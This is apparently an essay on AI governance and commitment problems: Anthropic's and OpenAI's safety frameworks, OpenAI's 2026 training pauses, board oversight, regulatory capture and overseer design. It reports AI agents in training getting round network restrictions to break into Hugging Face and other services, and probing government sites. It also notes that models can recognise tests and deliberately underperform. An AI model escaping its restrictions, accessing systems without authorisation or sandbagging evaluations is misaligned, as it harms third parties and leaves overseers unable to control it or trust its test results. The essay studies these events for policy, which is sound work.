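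A member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Economists often use this phrase to explain commitment. It comes from the story of Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him up before they passed the Sirens because he knew he would later want to get free.

In the February policy, Anthropic still firmly promised to keep its existing protections and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also set public safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It would delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first was if it had a clear lead and no competitor was about to develop such a model. The second was if it had strong evidence that every competitor that had such a model, or was about to have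 one, could make a convincing case for its safety. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.

That second condition is hard to meet, because one careless company could release Anthropic from its promise. If there were four such competitors and each independently had a 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were would be about 66%.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. But even the 2023 version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. A year later the company widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic nevertheless let people believe the promise was binding.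 Both had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

They also describe a flaw in the old policy that any self-imposed rule is likely to share. Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company therefore had a reason to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, and doing so might have let it avoid those measures without openly breaking its promise.

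Some of what Anthropic said it had learned was new, especially how little it could conclude from its tests. Its competitors' behaviour was less surprising, because the company had written an exception for it in 2023. The revision therefore looks mostly like a reaction to competitors, made after others did not follow Anthropic's lead as it had hoped.

But part of the story does resemble time inconsistency. Anthropic had wanted its promise to start a "race to the top", and to some extent it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California and New York later passed laws requiring developers to publish them. By 2026 the promise had already had much of its effect on others, while the most expensive part of keeping it lay ahead, which made it tempting to drop. Nothing shows that Anthropic reasoned this way. It changed the policy openly and, by its own account,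 before its models had reached the higher danger levels. The July 2026 version of the policy lists four more revisions made between April and July.

### OpenAI's escape clause and its two pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises to reduce the risks sufficiently before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Since 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly what it is doing.

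A company doesn't break a safety promise by using an exception that was there from the start, such as a clause that lets it lower its standards if a competitor releases a model without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI, which has such a clause, decides for itself what counts as comparable. And if several developers have similar clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards.

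OpenAI had a good reason to stop work in the summer of 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that it was training and testing got round network restrictions and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

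OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the pause was partial, since other research and product work continued.

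By then OpenAI suspected that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had put a model at that level.

OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that a research model had gained limited internet access and that the company's agents had probed government websites. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

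These pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop even when competitors are close, but weaker evidence that it will keep a promise to stop. OpenAI halted some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. It also said it needed safeguards beyond those in its framework. It seems to have been responding to new information at its own discretion.

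OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. A model that breaks into other companies' computers can get its developer sued, and it might attack the developer's own systems too. In the earlier example, this is like raising the company's own cost from 12 to more than 18, where it gains nothing by continuing. Neither training pause lasted longer than about two weeks. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would stop for a year over a danger that only its own researchers could see.

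Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". By that standard, OpenAI has shown that it can stop, because it paused even though its framework had an escape clause. Anthropic dropped its better-known promise to pause before anyone could see whether it worked. These cases suggest that the wording of a framework is a poor guide to what a company will do.

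OpenAI has since tried to turn its recent practice into a general rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as an "aspirational north star".

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

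The most famous attempt to restrain a developer from inside was on 17 November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with the board. The dismissal had nothing to do with a safety framework. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within days Altman was chief executive again and most of the board had gone.

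OpenAI had promised that a board serving humanity rather than investors would have the last word. Staff and investors joined the company on those terms, then opposed the board when it used its power. This resembles time inconsistency more closely than anything that has happened to the frameworks, because people accepted an arrangement in advance and rejected it once it went against their interests. But they may also have thought that the board had made a bad decision and explained it badly, and so objected to this use of its power rather than to the arrangement itself. Either way, the board had legal authority over a company that could not survive without its staff, whereas a central bank does not face the risk that all its employees will leave at once for a competitor.

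Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, concludes that a board isn't enough. He proposes protecting safety staff inside the company as the law protects governors of the Federal Reserve. He points to the limits on dismissing governors and to the Fed's own income, which means it doesn't depend on Congress for money.

He uses OpenAI as his example. In 2024 its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated every year and had no protection against dismissal. If the group decided that a danger the team had found wasn't serious, it could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but its information came from people the chief executive had chosen.

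Caputo would require the board to approve appointments to these groups and would limit the chief executive's power to dismiss their members. The groups would report directly to the board. The company would also set aside funding for them that didn't depend on its growth, so staff who delayed a product would not risk their jobs.

His case for the Fed's independence rests on electoral incentives, not time inconsistency, but the same protections could help with both problems. A safety team that the chief executive can't dismiss could hold the company to a promise the chief executive no longer wants to keep.

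Caputo worries that protected teams would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go into the benefits of AI. He also notes that American courts had been turning against independent agencies for a similar reason, that they obstruct the executive. But he argues that the case for internal checks is stronger in a company, because a government still serves the public when it acts quickly, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. Even so, he thinks the events of November 2023 show that institutions may not be enough, and that outside regulation would be necessary.

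Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has gone as far as he suggests. OpenAI's leaders can still reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. If that decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company must also approve it. The extra check is sensible because the temptation is strongest in those cases. But Anthropic can still withdraw its promise, because its board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

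Even a perfectly protected safety team would have no power over other companies. If competition is the real obstacle to stopping, as Anthropic says, the solution has to come from outside the company.

### Companies that would benefit from being regulated

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how a legal rule can help companies keep promises they would like to make to each other. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company then adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can make the product safer at a cost. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

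The table below shows their simplest version with their cost assumptions, rescaled to give rounder numbers. Each unit of safety earns 10, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
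| 4 for the final product | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 for the final product | 2.9 | 7.1 | 10 | 41.4 | 0 |
| 5 for the developer's model, 10 for the final product | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

Without any rule, both companies would do better if each added 5 units. They could agree to this, but the specialist moves last. Once the developer has added 5, the specialist can earn 31.25 instead of 25 by adding only 2.5, which leaves the developer with 12.5. The developer foresees this, so it also adds only 2.5. The specialist's promise meets all four parts of the test for time inconsistency, and a law that makes both companies add 5 raises both their profits and doubles the product's safety. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

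A weak rule can reduce safety instead. Suppose the law requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 4, when the companies would have reached 5 without it. The developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the specialist must do it all. It earns slightly less revenue but saves the whole cost of safety, so its profit rises to 20. The specialist has no reason to exceed the legal minimum, so final safety falls from 5 to 4. With these numbers, any minimum between 3.75 and 5 has this effect. A lower one changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by doing no safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety.

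A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer takes nearly all the benefit. In practice, a specialist facing no profit would demand a bigger share. The result still matters for AI policy because voters have mostly complained about particular uses of AI. If a legislature responded with mild rules on those uses and none on the underlying models, it could make products less safe than if it had done nothing.

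The model assumes that companies earn more by making safer products. This is plausible when a hospital is choosing software, but much less so when the danger is an attack on people who never bought the product. The model also assumes that the regulator always punishes violations, whereas a real government may be tempted to allow the release of a dangerous AI system.

### A race that nobody can leave alone

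Competing with other frontier developers poses a different problem from keeping a promise to a business partner. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model this competition in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper summarised by UChicago Harris (2026). In their model, companies divide resources between speed and safety, and the first to reach AGI wins an enormous prize. Adding more companies makes each one spend more on speed and raises the chance of catastrophe.

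Companies may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that drops out still faces a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 1,000, because the other companies keep racing. Staying in raises that chance to 12% but gives the company a 30% chance of a prize worth 100. Its expected loss is 100 if it drops out and 90 if it stays, so it stays, even if it sincerely wants the race to stop.

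Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by committing itself to go slowly, because competitors should respond by slowing down too. The promise is time-inconsistent if the company would do better to break it once they have slowed down. Suppose a leader and a follower each get 6 if both go slowly and 3 if both go fast. If the leader goes slowly, the follower prefers to go slowly too, since racing ahead would get it only 5. But if the follower slows down, the leader can speed up and get 8, leaving the follower with 1. The follower expects this and races from the start, so both end up with 3. A way to make its promise binding would therefore be worth up to 3 to the leader.

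In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of the most capable models, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed. Both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, but neither said his company would slow down even if others did not. OpenAI later called for shared safety thresholds that developers would have to meet before building more capable AI, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or how a company would meet it.

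Such appeals can be both sincere and self-interested, since a rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. They can also commit a company to very little, because it can call for a rule that it doesn't expect any government to pass. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's efforts to obtain regulation have fallen short of what its own argument about competitors requires.

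*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) finds that a minimum safety standard can correct a race to release models, whereas a compulsory waiting period can make it worse. A company that would have released a model after 12 months of work may respond to a three-month wait by submitting the model after nine, so the public gets a less finished model on the same date. This depends on the company being unable to improve the model during the wait. But Anthropic trained a new filter during the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, so a review period need not stop all work on a model.

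Another possibility is to let companies choose their own promises and punish those that break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this with penalising every company that takes risks. In the paper's model, cutting corners speeds up development but may cause a disaster that destroys the company's winnings. If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for the group once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%, but companies tend to cut corners until the risk reaches about 78%. Penalising all risk-taking helps when the risk is between those figures but discourages useful speed when it is lower, and a regulator may not know how high the risk is. Punishing only companies that promise safety and then cut corners avoids discouraging useful speed, because a company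 that makes no promise remains free to take risks.

That freedom is harder to defend when a disaster would hurt people outside the industry, whose losses Han and colleagues leave out. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar weakness. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them revise a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. A developer can therefore withdraw an expensive promise before it has to act on it.

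## What a conservative AI overseer would look like

Rogoff proposed reducing inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than society does. The AI equivalent would be an overseer who gives more weight than society does to the harm from dangerous models. The earlier game about blocking a model gives a rough idea of how much more. In that game, the fast model brings benefits of 8 and expected harm of 5, so a government that weighs the two equally allows it. An overseer who multiplies all harm by more than 1.6 blocks it, because the weighted harm is then greater than 8.

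The safe model is worth 6 to society, but it may still carry some risk. If its benefits are 7 and its expected harm is 1, an overseer whose multiplier is above 7 would block it too.

| Overseer multiplies harm by | Fast model | Safe model | Developer's choice | Society gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 | Allowed | Allowed | Builds fast | 3 |
| Between 1.6 and 7 | Blocked | Allowed | Builds safely | 6 |
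| More than 7 | Blocked | Blocked | Builds nothing | 0 |

With a multiplier between 1.6 and 7, the overseer never has to block anything, because the developer knows a fast model would be blocked and doesn't build one. Above 7, society does worse than it would with no overseer, so the right amount of caution is again large but finite.

In the inflation example, a slightly stricter official was always slightly better. Here a multiplier of 1.5 achieves nothing, but any multiplier between 1.6 and 7 works equally well, so a government wouldn't have to find exactly the right person.

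A conservative overseer would have less room for error if careful work sometimes turned out badly. Suppose one in ten carefully built models has an expected harm of 5 instead of 1. With benefits of 7, such a model is still worth releasing, but any overseer strict enough to block fast models will block it too. Society then gets 6 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, an average of 5.4, which is still much better than the 3 it gets without the overseer. If more than half of carefully built models had the higher expected harm, society would be better off without the overseer, much as Rogoff's strictest official does more harm than good when shocks are large enough.

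Daniel Spulber and David Besanko applied similar reasoning to environmental regulation in 1992. They found that when an agency can't credibly promise to enforce a standard, legislators do better to give it a mandate that weighs companies' profits differently than the legislators themselves would. Whether the mandate should be tougher or softer depends on how the regulator's actions and the company's combine to affect profits. Toughness is the right choice in the blocking game because of that game's payoffs, and it might not be right in a game with different payoffs.

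The developer also has to know that the overseer's multiplier is above 1.6, and an overseer who has never blocked a model has given the developer no proof of that. The overseer's earlier career is one clue. Tom Winsor, for example, had a record of siding with consumers before he became Britain's rail regulator in 1999. But a past career is a weaker guide to how someone will weigh a danger that nobody has faced.

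### No monthly figure for catastrophe

An AI overseer would have no equivalent of the monthly inflation figure, and people disagree about what it should measure. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four meanings of "AI safety": making AI pursue the goals its designers intended, testing models for dangerous abilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to govern developers. An overseer could do well at one of these and badly at another.

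Suppose everyone agreed that the job was to prevent disasters. A careless overseer approves models that each have a 1% chance of causing one, and a careful overseer approves models that each have a 0.1% chance. If each approves 20 models a year, the careless overseer has about a 37% chance of a clean record after five years, and the careful one has about a 90% chance. Someone who initially thought an overseer was equally likely to be either kind would, after five clean years, still put the chance of carelessness at about 29%. A disaster wouldn't prove that the overseer was careless either, because a careful overseer has nearly a 10% chance of having one in five years.

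Walsh's contract and Svensson's target both depend on a published inflation figure, so neither has an obvious equivalent in AI oversight. An AI overseer would have to rely on indirect measures.

Incident reports are one candidate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. These incidents include losing control of a model, where this leads to death or injury, and a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, as the National Law Review explains. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The public can't request the reports, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the versions sent to legislators and the governor may also leave out what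 companies call trade secrets.

A developer can report only what it notices. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later. Counting reports can also mislead. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A competitor that disclosed none might have better models, or it might not be looking. If politicians judged an overseer by the number of incidents, the overseer would have a reason to discourage reporting.

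Test results have a different weakness. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that a benchmark score describes a model under one set of test conditions, but the public is exposed to a deployment, which includes the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. A meaningful result would be a failure rate for a stated mix of uses, with a confidence level and an expiry date. But the company deploying the model chooses what mix to state, and has an interest in that choice. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests from hackers. If the company says that 1% of requests will come from hackers, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If the true share is 10%, the rate is about 0.59%, roughly four times as high, even though every test was accurate. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, which would make a dangerous ability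 look weaker than it is.

An overseer could instead audit whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An audit can establish whether a document exists. But California's law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a developer with a weak framework could pass an audit while a developer with an ambitious framework fails. Wallsten argues that nobody yet knows how to tell whether these frameworks change what companies do.

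Bank supervisors avoid some of these problems by demanding documents and questioning staff about matters that standard reports don't cover. A company finds it harder to prepare for questions it can't predict. But the more an AI overseer relied on private judgement of this kind, the harder it would be for others to tell whether the overseer was doing a good job.

### Holding the overseer to account

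*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three checks on central bankers. The bankers publish minutes and hold press conferences, they must testify before legislators, and politicians can replace them through the appointments process. One check can make up for weakness in another, so a banker who explains decisions badly in public may still face hard questions from a committee. Rost argues that the checks work because legislators, helped by staff economists, can see for themselves whether inflation is on target.

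Rost thinks the checks would fail together if the official were a superintelligent AI with authority over people. Legislators might be unable to understand its reasons or assess its testimony, and it might find a way to avoid any penalty.

A human overseer of AI companies is a much easier case, since legislators can question and replace a person. But they would have no inflation figure to check the overseer's testimony against, so an overseer who was confident and wrong could satisfy them for years. If overseers came to depend on AI systems to test other AI systems, the situation would be more like Rost's, because both the overseer and the legislators might be unable to check the results.

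Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to supply some numbers by adapting bank capital rules. Under Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, banks with riskier assets need more capital to absorb losses. Mehta proposes a similar buffer for the models that developers use internally. A developer with a riskier model would have to do more testing, isolate the model more strictly or deploy it more slowly.

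Three measures would determine the size of the buffer. The first multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. If a model scored 0.8 and 0.5, this measure would equal 40% of its training computing power. The second adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour of testing through the public interface counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Buffers would grow when capabilities across the industry were advancing quickly and shrink when progress slowed. Mehta thinks this would help the scheme survive changes of government.

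Banks have gamed their version of these rules by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta wants standard scoring tables for AI for the same reason.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison fails in two ways. A bank's balance sheet has to balance, which gives auditors something to check, but AI capability has no equivalent rule. There would also be no way to step in after an AI failure, as a central bank can by lending to banks in a crisis. Mehta also concedes that the ratios could give false assurance. They measure exposure and effort, so a model tested for thousands of hours could still be dangerous in a way no tester had thought of.

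### Patients who never get the drug

An overseer that blocks everything will never approve a dangerous model. Drug approval provides some of the best evidence on the harm such caution does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make two mistakes, approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that rejecting every drug would eliminate the first mistake. The second mistake gets less attention. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, on a website critical of the agency, argues that the victims of a bad drug can be identified and may appear on television, whereas nobody can identify the people a rejected drug would have saved.

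Clinical trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. In the published version of the same research, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

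Montazerhodjat and Lo also show how to work backwards from an approval standard to the weight it implicitly gives each mistake. Outsiders could in principle estimate an AI overseer's multiplier this way, but they would need good estimates of the harm each model would do, which they lack.

The US Congress sped up drug approval by giving the FDA review deadlines and fees from drug companies. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimate that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at 56,000 years at most, even assuming that faster review was to blame for every later withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

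The deadlines may also have caused mistakes. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need new warnings (Harvard News Office, 2008). The FDA disputed this with its own statistics, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Both findings could be right, since reviews could be faster on average and still be rushed at the end. That would be a reason to give an AI overseer enough staff to decide quickly, not just a deadline.

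*Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* (Cardona, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that late approval of lung cancer drugs in five Latin American countries led to 8,694 avoidable deaths among men. This estimate is less secure because it rests on a correlation between death rates and the number of approved treatments, so it may attribute to the drugs some of the effect of other improvements in care. The paper also measures delay from the date of FDA approval, so the delay includes any time a manufacturer took to apply for local approval. The drug company Roche was a partner in the research.

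Caution is easier to justify for AI than for drugs, for two reasons. A patient with pancreatic cancer may have no other treatment, whereas people who can't use a blocked model can usually use last year's. And a regulator can withdraw a bad drug before most patients have taken it, but may be unable to reverse a catastrophe caused by AI. But a single frontier model has far more uses than a drug, so a long delay could cause a great many small harms that nobody would count.

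The FDA's experience also suggests that the job itself can make people cautious. If the public blames an overseer for every disaster and never for a delay, even someone with ordinary preferences will lean towards blocking. A government that appointed a cautious person could then get too much caution. An overseer with a multiplier of 4 would be a good choice in the game, but if fear of blame doubled it to 8, the overseer would block the safe model as well.

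### Other ways to bind a government

Delegation is only one way to make a government's promises about AI believable. Some alternatives help with the promise to block dangerous models, and others with the promise to keep rules stable once companies have invested.

A legislature could write capability thresholds into law, so that no official would have to decide whether to block a particular model. This would mainly help with stability, because companies could read the rule before they spent anything. It would help with blocking only if the legislature resisted changing the law when a valuable model crossed a threshold. Thresholds also go out of date, and Mehta warns that companies will behave strategically around a fixed one, for example by stopping just short of it. California's law uses the amount of computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related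 to danger. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more relevant, but it would bring back all the disagreements about tests.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened. In the game, the developer earns 10 from a fast model and 6 from a safe one, so it will build safely only if it expects the fast model to add more than 4 to the damages it pays. If the danger is a 1% chance of disaster, the damages for that disaster would have to exceed 400. A company worth 100 could lose at most 100, so its expected loss would be only 1 and it would build fast. For smaller and more frequent harms, liability is a good substitute for the blocking promise, because nobody has to give up a finished model. It provides less stability, since a company may not learn what a court considers careless until it has lost a case.

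California brought its case against OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. Politicians have been reluctant to go further. Wallsten notes that California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have made developers liable and that the EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability.

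Another option is an automatic trigger. Under Mehta's scheme, stronger controls would apply as soon as a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. Such a trigger helps with both promises, as long as politicians can't easily suspend it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe a rule that a government would have no wish to suspend. The government caps how far a developer can scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The cap is always where the government would stop if it controlled the technology itself, so it has no better policy to switch to. The developer may know more than the government, but if it goes slower than the cap, it does so because waiting might reveal a danger, and society benefits from that caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this is the only time-consistent rule among those that give society the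 best possible guarantee, whatever the developer has learned and however much it stands to gain. The rule therefore works without the government having to commit to it in advance.

A cap also applies before a model is finished, while the government has less to give up. However, the proof assumes a single developer and a government that shares society's aims and can enforce today's cap. A politician who wanted a boom before an election could set the cap too high. A developer that stays under the cap pays nothing, so investors are protected from the levy on data centres in the earlier example, but the cap may rise more slowly than the owner of a new data centre expected.

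The mildest option is an overseer that must publish its advice but can't block anything. Wallsten proposes such an institute, with about 14 scholars, a budget of $12 million a year and an endowment that its funder couldn't take back. Among other things, it would assess whether safety frameworks really constrain developers. Public advice helps with the blocking promise only if the embarrassment of ignoring it outweighs what the government gains by allowing the fast model, which is 3 in the game. Advice may do more for stability, because a government that invented a danger as an excuse to change the rules would have to explain why its own experts hadn't found it.

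An EU procedure shows how uncertain the effect of such advice can be. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something better left to member countries. If they cast at least a third of the available votes against it within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among national governments, not because it accepted the objections. Rost concludes that the parliaments succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal.

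## How AI companies can bend an overseer

An overseer with a clear mandate, a long fixed term and the right amount of caution could still give way to the companies it oversees. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the public forms expectations and the government acts, but nobody lobbies the government, offers its officials jobs or supplies the information it relies on. AI developers do all of these things. If they are the main threat, protecting an overseer only from politicians leaves it exposed to the larger danger.

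Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without dishonesty, because an official who hears from companies every day and almost never from the public may come to see things as the companies do.

### Large gains for a few, small losses for many

The classic explanation of regulatory capture comes from Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the article never uses that phrase. One of its examples is the American quota on imported oil, which by Stigler's figures cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Spread over about 200 million people, that was roughly $25 each, too little for most of them to notice. The oil companies shared the gain among far fewer owners, so they had good reason to pay lobbyists and support friendly politicians. A politician who opposed the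 quota would face determined opposition from the companies and get little thanks from consumers.

Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought any industry with enough political power would use that power to keep out competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they competed with the railways by serving two or more.

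Stigler's rule is too sweeping, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. In his own statistics, the railways' interests helped explain truck weight limits across the states, but the dates when states began to license various occupations fitted his theory only loosely.

His point about unequal stakes still applies well to AI safety. A rule that delays a frontier model costs one company a lot of money on a known date. Everyone shares the benefit, which is a slightly lower risk of a disaster that might never have happened.

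Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, add the problem that a regulator knows more than those it reports to. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to find out a company's true costs. The agency sometimes learns them and sometimes learns nothing. It can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it has found by reporting that it found nothing, and Congress can't tell when it is doing so. Because the agency can do favours only by hiding evidence, groups that gain from Congress's ignorance have more power than groups that gain from Congress being well informed.

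An AI overseer could hide a worrying test result in the same way. In the earlier blocking game, the developer gets 10 if the overseer approves its fast model and −4 if the overseer blocks it, so the overseer's silence would be worth 14 to the developer. Suppose the developer must give up 2 to provide an official with a benefit worth 1, because the favour has to be indirect. The developer could then offer a benefit worth up to 7.

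Laffont and Tirole find that the best response is to reduce what the developer has at stake. If the overseer could order repairs that left the developer with 5, the overseer's silence would be worth only 5 and the largest possible favour would be 2.5. The developer would still do better by building safely, which earns it 6. So if the model can be repaired, a milder penalty can make an overseer harder to influence without encouraging carelessness.

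Such favours are seldom bribes. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 draft lists other kinds: the hope of a future job, personal friendships and the industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. Companies can also work through elected officials with influence over the agency.

### Why protection from the president is not enough

American lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can dismiss its head only for good cause. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that this definition misses one of the main reasons for making agencies independent, which is to help them resist rich and well-organised industries. An industry can put pressure on an agency through the president, but also by challenging its decisions in court or donating to the members of Congress who control the agency's budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)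 from 1993 to 2001, recalled that legislators constantly threatened to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively.

Barkow thinks protection against dismissal is useful but easy to overrate. Officials usually resign when a president asks them to, so Lisa Cook's refusal to leave the Fed is unusual. The average presidential appointee leaves after about two years anyway.

Barkow therefore wants several further protections. An agency should have income that doesn't depend on an annual vote. The law should require its leaders to have relevant qualifications and should restrict the jobs they can take after they leave. State officials should be able to enforce the law when the federal agency doesn't, as New York's attorney general did with trading abuses that the SEC had not pursued. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that states can also act against AI developers.

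Two of these protections, rules on qualifications and rules on ties to industry, conflict for AI. Barkow notes that presidents have to look for scientific expertise when they choose a head of the FDA, which makes it harder to choose on loyalty alone. But many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and may own shares in those companies or want to return. If both sets of rules are strict, they could leave very few candidates.

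Her design is also easier to apply to a new agency than to an old one. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, replied that the design leaves largely unanswered what to do about an agency already captured by an industry. Congress could reform such an agency, but the public might wait a very long time. This is a reason to set up an AI overseer properly at the start, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it.

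### Learning what to regulate before it is too late

Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) bases its argument on that need for speed. A government can set the right rules for a familiar technology before the industry becomes powerful, but nobody yet knows the right rules for AI. Like Gans, Callander assumes that society learns about a technology's harms mainly by using it. But that use also makes the industry bigger and more politically powerful, so policymakers may no longer be able to adopt the right rule by the time they know what it is.

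Some invented numbers show how difficult this makes the timing.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
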